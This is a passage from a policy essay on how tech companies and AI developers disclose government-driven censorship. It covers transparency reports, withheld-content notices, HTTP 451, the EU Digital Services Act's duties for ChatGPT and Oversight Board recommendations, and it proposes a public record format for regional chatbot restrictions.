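The day after the hearing, Smith introduced the Global Online Freedom Act. According to CNET News, an early version would have legally required American companies' search engines to give users in restrictive countries the same results as users elsewhere. In *Congressional Testimony (Oral Version)*, Microsoft's witness, Krumholtz (2006), had already warned against any law that would in effect force the company out of China.

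By the end of 2007, the bill required disclosure instead. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Global Online Freedom Act of 2007* (2007) would have required search engines to give a new State Department office every term they filtered. Companies that hosted blogs and other content would have had to report the address of every page they removed or blocked.

This duty was the only measure in this history to cover both informal pressure and self-censorship. It applied when a foreign official made a request or any other "direct or indirect communication", and also when a company was following a country's general "policy or practice" of restriction. It would have covered both a phone call from a ministry and the list that Google had compiled by itself.

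However, the reports would have gone to the State Department. The bill did not require the companies to tell users anything or the new office to publish the reports. The duty covered only countries that the president designated, so it might not have applied to a friendly monarchy, and the president could waive it for reasons of national interest. A company that failed to report risked a civil fine of up to $10,000, a negligible sum for Google, compared with $2 million for improperly handing a user's personal data to a foreign official.

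The committee approved the bill by unanimous consent in October 2007, but it never became law, and neither did later versions.

### The Global Network Initiative

At the hearing, a congressman asked why the companies didn't refuse Chinese demands together. Schrage replied that their main Chinese competitor would be delighted if they did. But the companies had begun discussing common principles, and on October 28, 2008 they launched the Global Network Initiative (GNI) with human-rights groups, academics and investors. The negotiations had taken two years, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ joins launch of Global Network Initiative* (2008). The Berkman Center, a research center at Harvard, announced that the first corporate members were Google, Microsoft and Yahoo.

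GNI is a joint commitment with quite demanding rules on notice. Under these rules, companies should get government demands in writing, with the legal basis stated, and tell users clearly and promptly what they have blocked, why, and on whose authority. A company that insists on a written demand turns some informal pressure into something it can disclose.

Human Rights Watch doubted in 2006 that a voluntary code could change companies' behavior without a law to back it up, and the Global Network Initiative (GNI) does enforce its code leniently. Under its *Implementation Guidelines*, independent assessors review each company every two years. GNI's board, on which the companies have seats, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts and improving over time, so a company can pass even if some users don't receive notices.

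The assessors also depend on what companies are free to show them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI in 2013, after disclosures about US National Security Agency surveillance, because it no longer believed the corporate members could speak openly about what their own government made them do. In 2018, ten years after GNI's launch, a United Nations report still called the large platforms "enigmatic regulators".

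### Counts, notices and copies of orders

Individual companies and volunteers have since developed more specific kinds of disclosure.

| Measure | Whose decision | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Lumen database (2002) | Researchers, with copies from companies that choose to send them | The text of removal demands |
| Google's government request figures (2010) | Google | The number of requests from each country |
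| Twitter's "withheld" notices (2012) | Twitter | That a post or account is hidden in the reader's country |
| HTTP status code 451 (2016) | An internet standards body, with no duty to use it | That a page is unavailable for legal reasons |
| Netflix's list (2020) | Netflix | Each title removed, the country and the agency that demanded it |

Google published its first figures on removal requests in April 2010, four weeks after it stopped censoring google.cn. They covered the second half of 2009 and included 291 requests from Brazil and 188 from Germany. For China, Google printed a question mark, because Chinese officials regarded censorship demands as state secrets. That was more honest than printing a zero, but the figures still made some governments look less censorious than they were. Germany's count was high because it sends formal orders that a company can count, while a government that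 frightens companies into censoring in advance may not need to send any.

Twitter disclosed the most. From January 2012 it could hide a post in one country, leave a gray notice in its place, and send a copy of the demand to Lumen, a public database then called Chilling Effects. That October it withheld an account for the first time, blocking a neo-Nazi group's account in Germany. Users in Germany could see that the account had been withheld, people elsewhere could still read it, and anyone could look up the police request.

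But the published totals were badly incomplete. In *Known Unknowns* (2015), Rima Tanash and colleagues collected more than 20 million tweets from Turkish users in late 2014 and early 2015 and checked which ones Twitter had withheld. They found over a quarter of a million, about a hundred times as many as Twitter had reported for Turkey. Most were political, and many criticized the government. Some of the difference may come from how Twitter counted, since withholding one account hides all its tweets. Even so, a journalist who relied on the official totals would have greatly underestimated the censorship. The researchers could check Twitter's reports only because Twitter also put a notice on each withheld tweet.

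In April 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, Twitter stopped sending copies of demands to Lumen. No law required it to continue.

Status code 451 does a similar job for ordinary web pages. Web servers answer each request with a numeric code, and 451, named after Ray Bradbury's novel *Fahrenheit 451*, means that the page is unavailable for legal reasons. A server that returns the older 404 code for a censored page falsely reports that it can't find the page, much like a chatbot that denies having information. The standard for 451 recommends adding who made the demand, under which law, and which people and pages it affects. Its sample message is a joke in which a Roman law against insulting the state's majesty blocks a site run by the People's Front of Judea, from Monty Python's *Life of Brian*, but it would be a good model for a notice about Article 112.

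The code can also mislead. When the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, some American newspapers began showing European visitors a 451 page. They had decided that European readers weren't worth the trouble of compliance, and the code let them present this as a legal necessity, although the law had not ordered them to block anybody. The standard doesn't help with secret orders either, and it acknowledges that a government may forbid a website to admit that it received one.

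Netflix published its list in February 2020, about a year after the dispute over *Patriot Act*. It named nine titles that the company had removed in at least one country because of a government's written demand. Five were removed in Singapore, including three about cannabis and *The Last Temptation of Christ*. The list also included *Full Metal Jacket*, removed at Vietnam's demand, and the Saudi episode of *Patriot Act*. Each entry names the agency that made the demand, so critics know whom to blame. But a subscriber in Singapore who searched for one of the films would have learned of its removal only by reading a corporate report.

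The low total of nine probably reflects the counting method more than governments' influence on Netflix, because a list of removed titles leaves out series that were never made. In July 2020, for example, Netflix canceled *If Only*, a Turkish series, shortly before filming. Its writer, Ece Yörenç, said the authorities had refused a permit because one character was gay.

### Google's warning about search terms

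In 2012 Google tried to warn people in mainland China before they ran into censorship. When they searched its Hong Kong site for certain words, China's firewall often cut their connection for a minute or more. Even a search for the tourist city of Lijiang could trigger this, because its name contains the character 江, which means "river" but is also the surname of the former president Jiang Zemin.

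Google tested the 350,000 most popular searches in China to find which characters interrupted users' connections. From May 31, it highlighted those characters as users typed them and warned that searching for them might break the connection. Users could change the wording or search anyway. Google added that the interruption was outside its control and avoided the word "censorship".

Unlike the notice on google.cn, this one was Google's report of what the state did, not what Google did. It usefully identified the offending character for users. It may also have taught some of them to avoid sensitive words, so it could have made censorship both more visible and easier to live with.

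The Chinese authorities disabled the warning within about a day. Google changed its code to get around the block, and each side kept countering the other's changes. In early December, Google removed the warning and the help page that explained it without announcing the change. GreatFire disclosed the removal in January 2013. Google confirmed it but did not say why.

The episode is modest evidence that notices matter to censors, who would be unlikely to block a notice that had no effect. It also shows how weak a unilateral promise is. Google had fought for its users' right to know about the censored terms, but it then stopped telling them and did not announce the change.

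### How people react when they notice

The best evidence from real censorship is still Hobbs and Roberts's study of the Instagram block, which users could detect without a notice. A little under half of the active users in the mainland kept using Instagram, and one VPN app rose from below 1,000th place to the top ten in China's iPhone store. But these users had lost something they already valued, whereas someone who sees a notice about missing search results may never have wanted them and might well ignore the notice.

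A notice may also make people more accepting. For *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (2019), Shagun Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18 percent thought the removal was appropriate, and 37 percent didn't understand why it had happened. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and felt better about posting again.

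This is good news for a site enforcing sensible rules. It is more worrying if a government ordered the removal, because a polite explanation could make an unjust removal seem reasonable. The survey can't show whether that would happen, since Reddit's moderators are volunteers rather than officials, and people who got an explanation may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

Notices can also change how people judge content without one. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues tested this with warnings about false news in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020). They showed 1,568 people a mix of true and false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw some of the false headlines stamped "false" and the rest unmarked.

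| Headlines | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|
| False, in the group that saw no warnings | 29.8% |
| False, with a warning | 16.1% |
| False, unmarked, in the group that saw warnings | 36.2% |

The warnings worked on the headlines that carried them. But people apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline and found nothing wrong, so they trusted the unmarked false headlines more than they would have if no headline had carried a warning.

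Pennycook and colleagues studied falsehoods, but the same reasoning could easily apply to censorship. A reader who often sees "withheld in your country" may conclude that everything else is complete. That conclusion would be wrong if a company discloses formal orders but not phone calls or its own guesses about what officials want, and governments would have a reason to phone instead of issuing orders. In the study, the effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. A company can't easily do the same for censorship, because it would have to certify that nobody had influenced the material it left unmarked.

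## What AI developers must disclose about regional changes

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA; Council of the European Union, 2022) places binding disclosure duties on ChatGPT. Legislators wrote it mainly for services that carry other people's material, such as social networks, so it doesn't suit chatbots well, but it could still reveal some regional changes. By comparison, the FTC's statement on hidden changes is only a proposal, and OpenAI could withdraw its promise to flag legal omissions in each ChatGPT response.

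### Orders, terms and yearly reports

Suppose a court in an EU country finds that ChatGPT keeps making defamatory claims about a local businessman, and orders OpenAI to stop. Under the DSA, the order must include its legal basis, the reasons the content is illegal and the name of the issuing authority, and it can cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. OpenAI has to tell the authorities whether and when it complied. At least once a year, it also has to publish the number of orders it received, by country and type of illegal content.

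This would leave a decent record for a social network but a much less complete one for a chatbot. The yearly report would show that the country had issued a defamation order, but not what ChatGPT had stopped writing. OpenAI would also have to inform "the recipient of the service concerned", which for a deleted post is the person who posted it. Nobody posted ChatGPT's sentence, so it isn't clear whom OpenAI should tell, and the rule doesn't mention people who later ask about the businessman.

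The rule on terms of service has a similar gap. It requires a company to describe any restrictions it places on information that users provide, including the tools it uses to enforce them. This probably covers a ban on requests for campaign posters in one country, since a prompt is information from a user, but it might not cover an instruction to the model to leave a minister's scandal out of its answers.

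The duty to report on automated moderation is more promising. Companies must publish indicators of their tools' accuracy and possible error rates. If OpenAI used a filter to block certain prompts in one country, outsiders could learn something about the filter's mistakes.

However, the yearly count covers only orders from EU member states. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers to comply with an order from Thailand or the United Arab Emirates, the count wouldn't include that order.

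### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

These general duties already applied to ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine, which adds stricter duties. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing already had this designation.

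The new duties begin four months after the European Commission notifies the company. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026.

By then, OpenAI must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates in the EU, including risks to elections, civic discourse and the freedom to receive information, and it must repeat the assessment every year. The DSA requires it to consider "specific regional or linguistic aspects, including when specific to a Member State", which is the closest the law comes to addressing regional model behavior.

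If ChatGPT guessed users' locations from their language, it might give a Thai speaker in Berlin a shortened answer about insulting the Thai king. No EU law would require that omission, so OpenAI would have good reason to treat a pattern of such answers as a risk to freedom of information. The EU's Digital Services Act wouldn't require OpenAI to assess the omission if it reached only users in Bangkok.

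OpenAI must also assess these risks before it launches any function likely to have a critical impact on them. It isn't clear whether a national version would count. The version of ChatGPT for Estonian students seems too harmless, but one that taught pupils a ruling party's account of history might qualify. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May, 2026) points out that AI systems change quickly and that companies have little guidance on when to reassess them.

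OpenAI must reduce any serious risk it finds. The DSA lists giving users more information through the interface as one possible measure, so a notice in each affected answer would be a natural remedy. But the company can choose other measures if they work.

Every year OpenAI must pay for an independent audit of its compliance with the DSA. The auditors are entitled to all relevant data and to answers to their questions, so they could ask to see a regional system prompt or filter that an outside tester could only infer. Because they check only for compliance, OpenAI might pass after carefully assessing a regional restriction and keeping it. The public version of the audit report can also leave out confidential information.

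Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and that others, including researchers at nonprofits, have a right to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. A similar team could ask OpenAI how often it blocks political questions in each EU country.

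OpenAI could object that some of this is a trade secret, which the access rules protect. Researchers also withdrew six of the eight applications that Germany's regulator had received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports. Eight applications are too few to prove much, and people withdraw for many reasons, but quick results seem unlikely.

The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026), by the British law firm Burges Salmon. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu 200 million euros for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products. The fine came two years after Temu's designation. At that pace, a decision against OpenAI would arrive in the second half of 2028, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced the model that prompted the complaint.

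### Answers written without a search

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries. The EU's Digital Services Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. ChatGPT fits this definition well when it writes an answer from web pages it has just retrieved. If OpenAI removed critical news sites from the pages ChatGPT reads in one EU country, it would be hard to argue that the resulting answers fell outside the law.

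Answers that come only from what the model learned in training are a harder case. Lorente and Gardhouse, who wrote before the designation, argue that the DSA should cover these answers too. They reason that training compresses much of the web into the model, so answering from it serves the same purpose for the user as searching an index. They think a narrower reading would put form over substance.

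Their reading makes sense as policy, because otherwise a company could avoid scrutiny by moving a restriction from its search results into post-training. It is less convincing as an interpretation of the text, because a model that answers from its training isn't searching any websites. A court might decide that the comparison with an index is too loose.

The Commission hasn't settled the matter. It calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, doesn't seem to separate its functions. They note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messaging, so a designation needn't cover everything a product does. But OpenAI also has to assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may be one. The question could end up in court. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search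 engine’ in the EU* (2026) reports that Amazon and Zalando have already challenged their designations there.

The choice of category also affects which rules apply. The DSA forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, but only on online platforms, which publish material their users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT partly a platform, because people can publish custom versions of it with their own instructions, but the Commission designated it only as a search engine. Even if the ban applied, it probably wouldn't cover a misleading omission, because it is aimed at tricks such as making a subscription hard to cancel.

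OpenAI has separate duties under the EU's AI Act, including technical documentation for general-purpose models. Burges Salmon warns that the two laws don't fully correspond and may conflict.

### What companies publish about government requests

A government can ask an AI company to hand over a user's conversations or to change its model's answers. Companies publish much more about requests for conversations than about requests to change answers.

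Oversight Board member Asare-Kyei writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic both report how many requests governments made for users' prompts and the model's responses, how many the company complied with, and how many accounts were affected. These figures matter to someone in Bangkok who has asked about the king, since a police officer reading her conversation could do her more harm than an incomplete answer. But she can't learn from them whether the answer was complete.

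OpenAI also publishes a policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. The company considers the effect on human rights when it evaluates these requests, and says it may inform users unless the law forbids it. Saying it "may" inform users is a much weaker commitment than its promise to flag legal omissions in ChatGPT.

Google and Meta, which have more experience with this kind of reporting, publish pages about government demands to remove search results, posts and other content. The Oversight Board wants AI companies to learn from them. The format is hard to apply to AI models, though, because a request to describe a war differently may affect thousands of future answers instead of one post with an author, an address and a date.

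A simple count of requests could be misleading. A request for one person's chat history affects one account, but a report that listed a single request to change a model's answers would look reassuring even though that request could affect everyone in a country.

A count of requests would also miss governments that influence a model without making one. For example, a ministry that buys a chatbot can write its preferences into the contract. The Global Network Initiative's October 2025 *GNI Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* recommends that companies disclose such interventions too, "where possible". It also recommends that they publish the findings of their human-rights assessments and communicate in local languages.

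### What the Oversight Board recommends

In July 2026, after finding that several models were more reluctant to criticize repressive governments, the Oversight Board recommended that AI companies publish how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training and fine-tuning to reviews before release and changes afterward. Disclosure limited to the finished chatbot would leave out any government influence on the training data.

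The Board also wants companies to publish a policy on demands that conflict with human-rights law, and to tell the businesses and governments that build on their models about restrictions. A school that buys a chatbot could then find out what the developer had already changed.

The Board's most ambitious recommendation is that companies tell users when a legal restriction, a company policy, a formal request or informal government pressure has led to a refusal or influenced an answer, and that they name the jurisdiction and the restriction. This version appears in the summary, while the closing section mentions only legal restrictions. The summary's version is better because it also covers informal government pressure, such as phone calls.

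But a developer can't give notice of an influence it doesn't know about. A model's caution about the Thai king may come from its training data, without anyone at the company having intended it. Asking the model for its reasons wouldn't help, since the Board warns that a model's stated reasons are unreliable. A trustworthy notice therefore has to be based on the company's own record of a deliberate change. The Board asks companies to look for unintended restrictions, report them and fix them. For these, published test results would be more useful than notices.

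Meta has shown that some of this disclosure is practical. In 2024, on the Oversight Board's recommendation, it began telling users when it had removed their content because of a government request, and it published evidence that the notices had reached them. A removed post is an easier case than a chatbot's answer, but the example answers the objection that companies can't keep track of why they removed something.

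The Board has no power over other AI companies. When the Associated Press asked several of them about the study, it got no immediate replies, according to PBS News' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*.

### Asking the governments instead

In 2026 the Board also sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to get users' prompts or models' responses, to make a model produce or withhold particular information, or to make it promote or avoid particular views. It also asked for examples of such contact and the legal basis for it.

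| Country | Agencies | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6 | No information or no relevant policy |
| Germany | 1 | No information or no relevant policy |
| India | 4 | Three had no information or policy; the Election Commission refused |
| South Africa | 1 | No formal reply |
| United Kingdom | 4 | Two had no information or policy; two gave other grounds |

None of the agencies provided what the Board had asked for. In Britain, the Home Office and the media regulator Ofcom said they had no information or relevant policy. The technology department replied that the request would cost too much to answer, then didn't respond when the Board narrowed it. London's Metropolitan Police had no relevant policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding other information, citing national security and criminal investigations among its reasons.

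India's Election Commission refused the request, citing commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again when the Board appealed. An agency with nothing to disclose would probably say so, as the other three Indian agencies did. But the refusal doesn't show that the Commission had asked any company to change its model, because officials sometimes cite exemptions out of habit.

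Most of the other agencies may have been telling the truth. An agency that has never contacted an AI company has no records to release, and one that relied on phone calls may have none either. The choice of countries also limits the results. The Board looked for places where governments often make demands of social networks, but it also needed a working freedom-of-information process, which makes it hard to study the governments most likely to give secret orders.

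Asare-Kyei's conclusion that the public is largely uninformed is fair. The replies are evidence of secrecy, or at least poor record-keeping, but not of widespread interference. They also suggest that reporters and researchers will have to get this information mainly from the companies.

### A record for one regional change

A company could publish a short record of every regional change it makes on purpose. In a hypothetical case, a developer offers a chatbot in Thailand, and its lawyers advise that repeating statements that led to convictions for insulting the king could itself be a crime. The developer decides to leave out only quotations of those statements.

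| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Thailand, based on the user's account and network address, not language |
| Legal basis | Criminal Code, Article 112 |
| Who asked | No government; the company acted on legal advice |
| Layer changed | A filter on answers in the consumer app |
| Topics affected | Quotations of punished statements; prosecution figures and criticism of the law stay |
| Notice shown | "I left out quotations because repeating them may be an offense in Thailand." |
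| Review date | June 1, 2027, or earlier if the law changes |

The "Who asked" line may be the most useful. Users of google.cn had no way to learn that Google had worked out for itself what to filter. A Thai lawyer could read this entry and tell the company it was being too cautious. If a ministry had made the request by phone, the company would name the ministry in the entry and state that it had issued no written order.

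A Thai student in London would learn from the jurisdiction line that she should get the full answer, and she could complain if she didn't. Businesses using the same model would learn from the disclosed layer that the filter is in the app and doesn't affect them. If the developer had added the restriction through post-training instead, those businesses would know to check whether the model they use includes it.

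Researchers could test the record's line on topics by asking the chatbot 50 questions about prosecutions under the law and criticism of it, once from a Thai connection and once from an Australian one. If the chatbot refused many more of them in Thailand, either the filter was blocking too much or the record was false. Restrictions tend to spread to related subjects, so the developer should run this test itself and publish the results with the record.

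A review date matters because companies forget to remove restrictions. German game publishers took swastikas out of their games for years under a reading of the law that the ratings board later abandoned. A date doesn't guarantee careful thought, but someone at the company would at least have to decide to keep the restriction.

Most of this disclosure would take little extra work when a government issues a proper order. EU authorities already have to state the legal basis, their reasons, the territory and the ways to appeal. A company could copy these details into the record, and should include the ways to appeal.

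The record would be more awkward for a government's own chatbot. If OpenAI built the version the Emirates reportedly wants, the entry under "legal basis" might have to read "none, requested by the customer", and the topics listed might include criticism of the monarchy. If the Emirates refused to buy the chatbot with these disclosures, OpenAI would at least learn how much the deal depended on secrecy.

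### Banned topics, gag orders and ignored notices

Publishing a list of banned topics has disadvantages. A ministry could see which restrictions a company had accepted in a neighboring country and ask for the same ones. Users might avoid a whole subject, as some may have done when Google highlighted the search terms that triggered Chinese censorship. A record that repeated the banned material could also break the law it described. This last problem is the easiest to avoid, because a record can name the kind of statement without quoting any, as the Thai example does. Governments looking for restrictions to copy can already test a chatbot themselves, so secrecy mostly keeps the information from people with less time and money.

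Gag orders are a more serious problem, and most of the rules and promises allow for them. OpenAI's policy on removal requests makes an exception where the law forbids telling users, and the Global Network Initiative's recommendation applies only "where possible". Even the DSA's duty to notify people about orders leaves national rules on court procedure in place.

A company under a gag order could still publish the record when the order expires, or publish it now with some lines blank. Google did something similar in 2010 when it printed a question mark in place of a figure for China. A company could also state, country by country, that its records are complete, and withdraw the statement when it receives a secret order. This is risky, because a court might treat the withdrawal as a breach, and the company's local staff would face the consequences. A company that can't safely do any of this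 should at least avoid claiming that its public list is complete. Pennycook and colleagues' study of false-news warnings suggests that people trust unlabeled material more when other material is labeled.

People also ignore notices. Lorente and Gardhouse cite research finding that people using Google click through to other sites only about half as often when an AI summary appears. Very few people would click from a chatbot's answer to a page about Article 112. The developer therefore has to state what is missing in the notice itself, in a sentence or so. It should show the notice only when the omission could matter to the user, because people who saw legal warnings under every answer would soon stop reading them.

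The full record can be useful even with far fewer readers. Twitter's users probably didn't study its notices either, but Tanash and colleagues used them to show how much Twitter's published totals left out.
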